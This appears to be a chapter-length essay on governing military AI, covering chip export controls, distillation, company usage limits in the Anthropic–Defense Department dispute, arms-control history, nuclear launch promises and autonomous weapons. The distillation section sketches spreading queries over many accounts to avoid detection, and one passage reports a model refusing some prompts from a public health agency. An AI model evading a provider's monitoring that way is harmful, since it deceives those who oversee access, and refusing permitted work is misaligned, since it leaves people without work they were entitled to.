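Sweijs and Romansky divide the life of a military AI system into production, proliferation, deployment and employment, meaning its use in operations. They want norms to cover all four stages. For example, control of a system that finds trucks in drone video passes from one group to another as it moves through these stages.

Researchers and companies control the production of AI. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of programs that find objects in pictures. Its creators built it for general use and trained it on chips that a few companies design and manufacture.

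YOLO's creators had to do little more than put it online for it to proliferate, since anyone could then download it. In 2020 its lead creator, Joseph Redmon, announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research, partly because of its military applications. Other programmers released new versions within months, and Redmon had no control over who used YOLO.

At deployment, a defence ministry and its contractors take control. They train the program further on military footage, install it on a drone and connect it to the camera. In the field, commanders and operators decide what to do when the program marks a truck, and the law of war applies to their decisions.

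Governments therefore have the most authority over the last two steps, but by then the capability may already have spread to states and armed groups that never accepted the norm. Rules for the earlier steps would reach those groups too, but would also burden researchers who have never dealt with an army. Responsibility is also hard to assign. If the drone hits a school bus, the cause could be the original program, the contractor's extra training or the officer's haste. Sweijs and Romansky argue that nobody can assign responsibility without knowing where each part was made, bought and processed.

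The developer of a closed model, which customers can use but not download, keeps more control than Redmon did, because it can refuse a customer or write limits into a contract. Armed forces could avoid depending on such developers by building their own models, but they struggle to match private companies' money and talent, and would still have to buy the chips.

### Why policy settled on chips

Governments could also try to control the computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people that go into a model, though some of these are much easier to restrict than others.

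| Input | What helps a government control it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones | Civilian industry needs the same chips, and older ones can run finished models |
| Data | Armed forces can lock away their own footage | Developers collect much of their data from public websites, and models can generate more |
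| Algorithms | A company can keep a new method secret for a while | Researchers publish many methods, and copying costs nothing |
| Skilled people | Governments can restrict visas and some kinds of work | People change jobs and take their knowledge with them |

Chips are the best input to control, mainly because the other three are so hard to contain. Making advanced chips is so expensive and difficult that a few companies dominate the market, so a government that can influence those companies can influence everyone who buys from them. Chips are also the easiest input to monitor. But a limit on chips mostly restricts training. The truck-finding program can run on an old processor, and the limit may barely affect an army that already has a finished model.

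The United States introduced its current system of chip export controls on China in October 2022. Exporters need a licence to send China chips above a certain level of performance or the machines for making them. Americans also need a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Nvidia responded by designing slightly restricted chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the Commerce Department changed its performance test to cover those too. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-speed memory, which AI chips depend on.

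In January 2025 the department tried to extend its controls beyond hardware to the trained parameters, or weights, of the most capable closed models. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to copy. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In January 2026 it also relaxed the chip controls, agreeing to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. More powerful chips stayed under the stricter policy.

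One side imposes export controls and the other objects, so they are not a norm in the sense of a shared expectation. Their supporters can argue that they slow a rival's military progress without requiring trust, and that Washington could offer to lift them in return for concessions. A truce between the United States and China in late 2025 gives some evidence that supply restrictions can be traded, although it put no limits on military AI. China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, for a year, and the United States suspended some of its own export rules.

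The controls have also worsened relations between the United States and China. In December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Sweijs and Romansky describe a general pattern in which states come to see global supply chains as a danger and work to hold each other back. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, Washington will have less to bargain with, and inspectors will find it harder to trace new chips through a few cooperative manufacturers.

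### Two ways around the chip controls

A country that can't buy enough chips to train a leading model can download an open-weight model that someone else trained. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks. Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index. The real gap is probably larger, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

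If freely copied models stay only months behind closed ones, diplomats still have very little time. An ability that only two or three companies have this winter could be on any army's servers by next winter. Even if those companies' governments agreed on strict rules for closed models, the rules would not cover freely copied models with the same ability.

Publishing the weights also removes most of a developer's means of enforcing limits. The licence can forbid military use, but the developer can't see who is running the model or cut them off. It can still decide what to teach the model. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. That is a sacrifice for a company competing on benchmarks, but the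 published model is still far better at hacking than the previous one, which scored 33 percent. Users can also train a published model further to restore some of what its developer left out.

The other way around the controls is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes far less computing power than developing the same skills from scratch. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed in January 2025 that about 800,000 examples produced with its own large model were enough to make much smaller models good at reasoning. Anyone collecting that many answers from a competitor could spread the questions over 1,000 accounts, 800 to each, and few of those accounts would look different from a busy customer's.

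On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do distil models, and the practice is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing ones, but the US and Chinese governments share no norm that would make breaking those terms an offence between states.

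America's negotiating position depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Neither side offered a measurement, and each had an obvious reason to prefer its own version. If the official is right, American companies could widen their lead by policing their customers better, and Washington has less need of an agreement. If the other two are right, China will keep closing the gap whatever the companies do, and American negotiators should expect their position to weaken.

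### Company limits as norms

A company that keeps its model closed can set conditions on how others use it. Sweijs and Romansky distinguish "big N" norms, which governments promote to guide state conduct, from "small n" norms, which develop from the standards of companies and other non-state actors. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, likewise argues that a developer's policies on access and violations set norms for its users. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, tested how far such norms can bind a military.

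American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the defence department's work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance with those limits in place. The armed forces had therefore accepted a supplier's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, at least for one model, while Washington was opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons.

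In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that military decisions belong to the department and offered to help it move to another supplier.

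Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence contracts. The strikes on Iran, in which Central Command used Claude, began the next day.

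Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had found that Anthropic can't access a model once the department has installed it, so the company couldn't switch it off. Her finding only partly addresses the majority's concern, because developers also train models to refuse some requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control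 and Prevention, a public health agency.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The BBC learned in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but took about two months longer because so many systems contained Claude.

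The department's argument is easier to defend than the methods it used. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and an army has good reason not to plan a war around a supplier's rules. But "lawful" is a loose standard for learning systems, and a developer that has tested its model knows more about its reliability than most officers do.

Anthropic's limits did poorly as a norm on all three of Sweijs and Romansky's conditions. They could be adopted only for as long as the customer agreed to them. They were barely verifiable, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. Foreign governments knew even less. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relies on contract records that The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to obtain. Anthropic could enforce the limits only through its contract. Its strongest sanction was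 to stop supplying the model, which mattered little once the department had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of leading models tuned for military use.

The months it took to remove Claude suggest that a supplier has some leverage, at least for a while. If all the leading developers insisted on the same limit, the department would have no better supplier to turn to. But each developer would be tempted to take the contracts that the others refused, much like the states in the prisoner's dilemma. In any case, a Chinese planner would be unwise to count on an American company's policy to restrain the American military.

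### A security capability that nobody ordered

Companies also discover capabilities that neither they nor any government set out to build. One valuable example is codebreaking, which can expose an enemy's messages or let an attacker pose as a trusted user. Codebreaking is largely mathematics, which general models have become very good at.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using its Claude Mythos Preview model had found two new attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither affected any system in use. The work on HAWK took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, which most intelligence agencies could easily afford.

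On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected methods or explain how they had found the flaws. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) reports that both companies will move their own systems to new protection by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

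Existing rules hardly fit this case. The Wassenaar Arrangement's export list covers equipment "designed or modified" to break encryption, and nobody designed these models for that. The CCW experts closed the same gap for autonomous weapons by choosing the words "capable of". Under one of the eleven voluntary cyber norms of 2015, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, and the companies arguably reported responsibly by going to the US government. But the norm does not cover what a government may do with a weakness it learns about first. The National Security Agency (NSA), which on 2 December urged the most sensitive American networks to change their encryption at once, both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.

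Without a rule, the companies and officials had to improvise. The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. OpenAI had already decided in September to limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The NSA reportedly asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

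That argument is probably correct, though it also suits companies that want to continue. The flaws are in the mathematics, so restricting two companies' files does not stop anyone else with a good enough model from looking for them. If other developers really are only months behind, some could find the same weaknesses before most of the world has replaced the affected methods. The United States has briefed Britain, whose cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery is valid, as The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Governments that haven't been briefed have to judge how serious the threat is from a public statement that names no algorithms.

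## Rules for one use at a time

States have agreed on rules for poison gas, submarines and aircraft, but they have never agreed to keep chemistry or the internal combustion engine out of war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) see these rules as the closest precedent for military AI. They compare a ban on all military AI to a hypothetical pledge in the late nineteenth century to fight without industry. It would have been unclear whether such a pledge allowed soldiers to travel to the front on a civilian railway. Rules for particular industrial weapons had a better record. Some failed, but for reasons other than difficulty in defining a weapon such as the submarine or separating it from civilian technology.

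A rule for one use of AI can leave alone the uses that nobody objects to, such as predicting when an engine will need repair. An army could accept a limit on its drones and still use AI for translation and supply planning. The difficulty is choosing uses that states are both willing and able to limit.

### When states want restraint

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient India to the present. They explain the results by how much states wanted restraint (desirability) and whether they could sustain it (feasibility).

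How willing states are to give up a weapon depends mainly on its military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else is as effective. Most states have given up gas, although it has some value even against troops with masks, because the masks make it harder to see and shoot accurately.

States weigh a weapon's military value against what Scharre and Lamberth call its perceived horribleness. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills civilians indiscriminately, makes a crisis more dangerous or threatens the people in power. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, probably because it let a peasant with little training kill a knight. But the crossbow was too useful to give up, and it was widely used by the end of the twelfth century.

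A state's restraint also depends on its enemy's. In their shorter article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust but did not use it in battle against powers that could retaliate with gas. Legro attributed this restraint to the culture of armies, whereas Lamberth and Scharre attribute it to fear of retaliation and gas's limited usefulness. If Lamberth and Scharre are right, rules on military AI face an extra problem, because an army can't retaliate when its enemy's software breaks a rule if it never learns of the violation.

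### When states can keep it up

Feasibility depends on four things, the first of which is clarity. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Armed forces must also be able to comply in battle, which submarine crews could not do without giving up surprise. States need some way to see whether others comply, though spies and satellites may be enough. Finally, an agreement is easier when it needs fewer states. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded some complicated treaties partly because only two governments had to agree.

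Whether a rule is legally binding seems to matter much less. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, but they have largely kept to the guidelines of the Australia Group, a non-binding arrangement that limits exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons.

Scharre and Lamberth's summary of past attempts includes three to regulate how armed forces use a weapon instead of banning it. The submarine rules failed, a 1980 protocol on land mines failed, and another on incendiary weapons had mixed success. Complete bans did better on the whole. But states tend to ban weapons they can do without, so low military value may explain some of the success that Scharre and Lamberth attribute to simple wording.

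### Blinding lasers and the bombing of cities

In the early 1990s, governments worried that armies would soon field lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned them, and as of 2022 no armed force had fielded one, although many could have built them.

The ban on blinding lasers was desirable because armies gave up little. They could still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind people only temporarily. The ban was also clear, since it covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and doesn't mention power levels that engineers might later get around. An 1899 ban on gas weapons covered only gas released from projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. Complying with the laser ban is easy, because an army that never buys the weapon can't use it by accident. The ban has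 no inspectors, but a sudden increase in blinded soldiers would be hard to hide.

Governments wanted restraint in the bombing of cities too, but they could not maintain it. The 1907 Hague rules protected "undefended" cities. The delegates did not foresee that a city with anti-aircraft guns could still be nearly helpless. When war began in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany went on to bomb Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences, and Poland could do little to retaliate.

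Germany was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. Hitler ordered attacks on military targets and allowed no one else to order the bombing of civilians in reprisal. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin, and Germany began the Blitz. The limit on targets had been a matter of degree, and Germany had already moved it from ships to ports and factories. Crews could not reliably keep to it in the dark, and the British could not tell whether a raid on civilians was deliberate. Yet neither country dropped gas on the other's cities, even after both had stopped trying to spare civilians.

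Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose work Scharre and Lamberth build on, has called the laser ban a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons. The comparison fails on military value, because an army can use dazzlers instead of blinding lasers but may have no equally effective substitute for self-targeting drones when the enemy is jamming its radios.

### Four uses compared

Scharre and Lamberth mention nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cyber security as areas scholars were already studying, but do not rate them. The table applies their factors to four uses as they stood in late 2026.

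| Factor | AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Software that recommends targets | AI in cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low: leaders want to keep this power | High: the weapons still work under jamming | High: staffs can process more targets faster | High: it helps both spies and saboteurs |
| Perceived horribleness | Extreme: one error could kill millions | High: a machine chooses which person to kill | Moderate: an officer stands between the software and the victim | Usually low: most attacks harm data, though some endanger lives |
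| Clarity | High: either a person decides or no one does | Medium: "no people as targets" is simple, but tanks have crews | Low: careful checking is a matter of degree | Low: the same break-in can serve spying or sabotage |
| Ability to comply | High: leaders control these weapons centrally | Medium: software may mistake a person for an object | Medium: many officers work under time pressure | Low: malicious code can spread beyond its target |
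| Verification | Very low: command systems are secret | Low: wreckage seldom shows what chose the target | Very low: the evidence is on military networks | Low: investigators may trace an attack without learning what AI did |
| States needed | Nine | Dozens, and armed groups too | Any state that can obtain a capable model | Nearly all, and criminals too |
| Prospects | Good for a promise, poor for a limit that others can check | Fair for a ban, worse for detailed limits | Poor for limits on software, better for duties on officers | Poor, except for protecting particular targets |

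Cyber operations do badly on almost every factor, which fits the history of similar technologies. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) compares physical weapons with "non-kinetic" technologies, which work through information. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons all led to treaties. Cyber attacks led to reports by UN experts and some voluntary measures, and the automation of weapons and command systems led to no international controls. Dumbacher argues that leaders feel less urgency about non-kinetic technologies because the harm is less tangible and the uses are more varied. States might still agree to spare particular targets, such as hospitals or nuclear command networks, because such a rule would apply whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code.

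Of the four uses, software that recommends targets is the hardest to regulate. Armies value it, and its harm is indirect. The obvious rule is that officers must check its recommendations carefully, but how carefully is a matter of degree, as it was with the old limits on bombing.

Nuclear launch has the best prospects despite being nearly impossible to verify, so the factors can't simply be added up.

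### Promises about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary repeated the point.

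Other nuclear states have made similar promises, but with important differences in wording. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these promises.

| Who promised | When | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Pakistan | 2024 | The same actions, in a REAIM text that the other three also endorsed |
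| United States and China | 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 2026 | The nuclear field in general, where human judgment must play a "decisive role" |
| United States, under President Trump | 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

The list does not include Israel or North Korea.

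Russia's promise is the vaguest. In December 2024 Russia told the UN that human control was an important limit on military AI, but it objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into agreements because international law does not define them. Its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty went further and referred to decisive human involvement. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on that report, calls the line encouraging and apparently new for Russia. But the line describes Russia's own practice and leaves Russia to decide what counts as decisive.

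None of these states supported a similar demand when it came from others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The committee vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained.

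One possible reason is that the resolution covers whole systems, while the Lima statement covers only a decision. That can't fully explain why the United States voted against the resolution, since its own pledge extends to the actions that inform a decision. The United States also dislikes the idea of other countries making rules for AI. It had complained that a separate resolution on military AI might lead to a "global governance regime" for the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

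### Why no one had to verify the promise

Lamberth and Scharre expected in 2023 that an adversary would be unable to see whether a state was limiting AI in its nuclear command. By Sweijs and Romansky's three conditions, states can adopt the norm on launch decisions but can barely verify or enforce it.

States could adopt a rule that keeps nuclear launch decisions in human hands, because keeping that promise doesn't require trust. Suppose a government that leaves the decision to people scores 3 if its rival does the same and 1 if its rival hands the decision to software. If the government hands over the decision itself, it scores 2 and 0 in those two cases, because its own software might start a war by mistake. Human control is better by 1 whatever the rival does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by breaking the promise. The promise is also fairly believable without inspections,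 since few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

But a promise may change nothing if it only commits governments to what they already intend to do. It would matter most for a government that feared a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union had this fear in the 1980s and built a system called Perimeter to make sure its missiles could still be launched. By most accounts, Perimeter left the last step to officers in a bunker. A government with the same fear today might decide that a faster, fully automatic response was worth the risk. Keeping humans in control would then mean giving up that response, and no rival could check whether the government had kept its promise.

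The promise still has some use. An official who proposed automating the launch decision would have to explain why the government should break it, and foreign governments would have grounds to object. Scharre and Lamberth also find that agreements often build on earlier ones. The ban on land mines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions easier to reach, so a modest nuclear promise could be a starting point for limits that do require states to give something up.

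### What the promise leaves open

The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that nuclear states had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Meanwhile, armed forces are adopting the technology. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) recounts that in March the commander of US nuclear forces called AI and machine learning "integral" to his command's mission. He was talking about interpreting large amounts of data, so his remark does not show that AI already judges whether an attack is under way. Kimball is concerned that faster processing could weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

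Early warning is the clearest gap in rules that require human control of nuclear launches. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If he had believed the report and passed it on, Soviet leaders might have launched a nuclear strike even though humans were in full control of the decision.

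A warning system can shape a decision that a person makes. Suppose a hypothetical system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, there is only about a 1 percent chance that an alarm is real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, there is about a 91 percent chance that an alarm is real.

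Suppose the armed forces install a new AI model that raises false alarms on one day in 1,000, more often than they believe. In the crisis, the true probability after an alarm is about 50 percent, but the president's advisers still say 91 percent. Years of quiet peacetime operation might not expose the error, because a rival moves its forces differently in a crisis. Dumbacher thinks that using highly advanced AI to analyze warning data would very probably cause nuclear crises, because officers could not see how it had reached its conclusions. That seems too confident, since a good model might also catch errors that people miss, although officers would have trouble telling a good model from a bad one.

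The Lima statement does not cover the use of AI in early warning, because the president still makes the decision. The American, British and French formula seems to cover it, since a warning "informs" a decision. But an officer who glances at the model's conclusion and forwards it might satisfy the formula, because those governments have not agreed how much checking it requires.

A promise to keep humans in control also doesn't cover AI outside the nuclear command system. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) considers the credibility of second-strike forces, which must survive an attack to retaliate, and non-nuclear weapons that use AI. If a rival's software could find mobile missiles, their owner might feel pressure to fire them early, even with a person making the decision.

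### Banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest

Many governments favour a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons. The first tier would ban weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law or that states find unacceptable for other reasons. The second would allow the rest under conditions.

In 2021 the ICRC proposed such rules for autonomous weapons. It would ban those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, and armies would have to limit how long each weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes. Armies could use these weapons only where there are no civilians, and a person would have to supervise each one and be able to switch it off in time.

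Under these rules, an army could not send a drone to attack anyone it found in a trench. It also could not send one to attack any truck in a valley, because trucks are not military by nature. It could send one to hunt tanks for 20 minutes over a few square kilometres of empty land, provided an operator could call it back. That condition is hard to meet in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone.

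Scharre and Lamberth's history suggests that the first tier would hold up better in war. "No autonomous weapons against people" is nearly as simple as "no gas", while limits on time, area and surroundings resemble the rules on bombing. Land mines are the closest comparison, because states tried both approaches on them. The 1980 protocol let armies use mines under conditions meant to protect civilians, such as marking minefields near towns. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. After the Ottawa Convention banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, states removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines from their stocks. The comparison favours a ban, but it isn't a fair test, because the states that joined were those most willing to do without mines.

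A simple ban on targeting people would still be hard to check, because a software update could turn a drone that hunts tanks into one that hunts soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting features that outsiders can see. If states feared swarms of small drones that kill people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carried. Cold War treaties did something similar when they limited whole classes of missiles instead of checking which ones had nuclear warheads. A ban on small armed drones would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomy, but much harder to adopt, because it would also cover the human-piloted drones that both sides in Ukraine depend on.

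Neither tier has become a treaty. *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Russia refused to back an immediate ban in October 2026. Euronews reported that Russia held up the CCW's talks the following month.

### One model under several rules

Separate rules can leave gaps when the same model does several jobs. Suppose an army uses a general model to interpret satellite images for its target lists, and its nuclear command receives the same interpretations. The model mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers leaving their base. The error puts the trucks on a list of recommended targets and, in the same hour, contributes to a warning that the enemy is preparing a nuclear attack. A rule on autonomous weapons doesn't apply because officers choose the targets, and neither does a rule on nuclear launch, because the army bought the model to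 interpret images for conventional war. The example may not be far-fetched, because Kimball notes that in 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces saw potential for AI to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively.

One reply is to attach rules to decisions instead of systems. States could allow only a head of government to order a nuclear launch, require an officer to review every target before a strike, and require a minister to approve any cyber attack on a power grid. Such rules would apply whichever model an army used and would not need rewriting when a new one appeared. SIPRI records that the CCW experts have already agreed on a general principle of this kind, that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Lamberth and Scharre apply a similar idea to observable behaviour. For example, states could agree on how crewless warships should act near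 other vessels without asking what software steers them.

Decision rules close many of the gaps, but they don't stop one faulty model from misleading several people at once. Suppose a commander acts on a warning only if a second source confirms it, and each source gives a false alarm one time in 1,000. If the sources are independent, both will be wrong together one time in a million, but if they rely on the same model and make the same mistakes, that rises to one time in 1,000 and the second check adds nothing. A useful decision rule would have to require sources that don't share a model, so states would have to negotiate about the systems as well as the decisions.

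In a cyber operation, an AI agent may take thousands of steps inside a network, and the minister who approved the operation will not have decided on most of them. States would have to specify which steps need fresh approval, such as moving from copying data to shutting down equipment.

States may also reject a rule on decisions for the same reason they reject limits on systems. The UN's draft framework on autonomous weapons included a requirement that people review targets selected by AI until the United States and Russia forced negotiators to drop it, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Both governments promise human control over nuclear weapons, where they give up almost nothing by doing so, but reviewing each target would slow their forces in every war they fight.

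## Rules that can keep up with improving systems

A rule that a person must review each target could last for decades because it doesn't mention any technology, but a limit on what an AI system can do, or on the computing power that goes into it, may be out of date within a year or two. Diplomats work much more slowly. The CCW experts first met in 2017 and took almost nine years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

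### Too early, then too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time they know what harm it does, industries and armed forces have organized their work around it.

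Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, illustrate the dilemma in arms control. The United States first tested them in 1968 and deployed them in 1970. It was still ahead of the Soviet Union when the two countries signed the SALT I agreement in 1972, which did not limit multiple warheads. The Soviet Union then put multiple warheads on its own, larger missiles, and American planners began to fear a first strike, since one missile could destroy several silos. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said he wished he had thought the consequences through more carefully. The two countries agreed to ban such warheads on land-based missiles in 1993, but that treaty never took effect.

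Because Collingridge did not think better forecasts would solve the problem, he advised governments to choose technologies and policies that they could easily reverse after a mistake. By that standard, military AI is already somewhat entrenched, since the Pentagon needed months to remove a single supplier's model.

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argue that AI is especially hard to regulate because the speed and power that make rules urgent also put effective rules out of reach. AI improves faster than officials can legislate, companies hold most of the expertise, and governments that might restrain AI want its power for themselves. Collingridge's two stages can therefore overlap. An army may come to depend on a system whose abilities are still changing, so the system is already hard to change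 when officials still don't know what they are regulating.

### How a threshold ages

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (additions and multiplications). The developer must then test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The number of operations is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities become clear only later.

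Two rates of progress affect how long such a number stays useful. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or about 169-fold over two years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

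| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running an analysis that now costs $1 million | $1,000,000 | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| Operations to train a model that now takes 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch AI's figure tracks the cost of running finished models, while the EU's threshold counts the operations used to train them, so dividing that threshold by 169 would be a mistake. Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the amount of computing. For example, a 13-fold price drop in one year could come from a threefold drop in the computing needed for each answer, chips that are half as expensive to use, and competition that cuts profit margins. Training can even take more operations while each answer takes fewer, as happens when a developer trains a small model on far more data than usual.

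Even at the slower rate, a model that stays just under the legal threshold of 10²⁵ could, after two years, be as capable as one that needed 8 × 10²⁵ when legislators chose the threshold.

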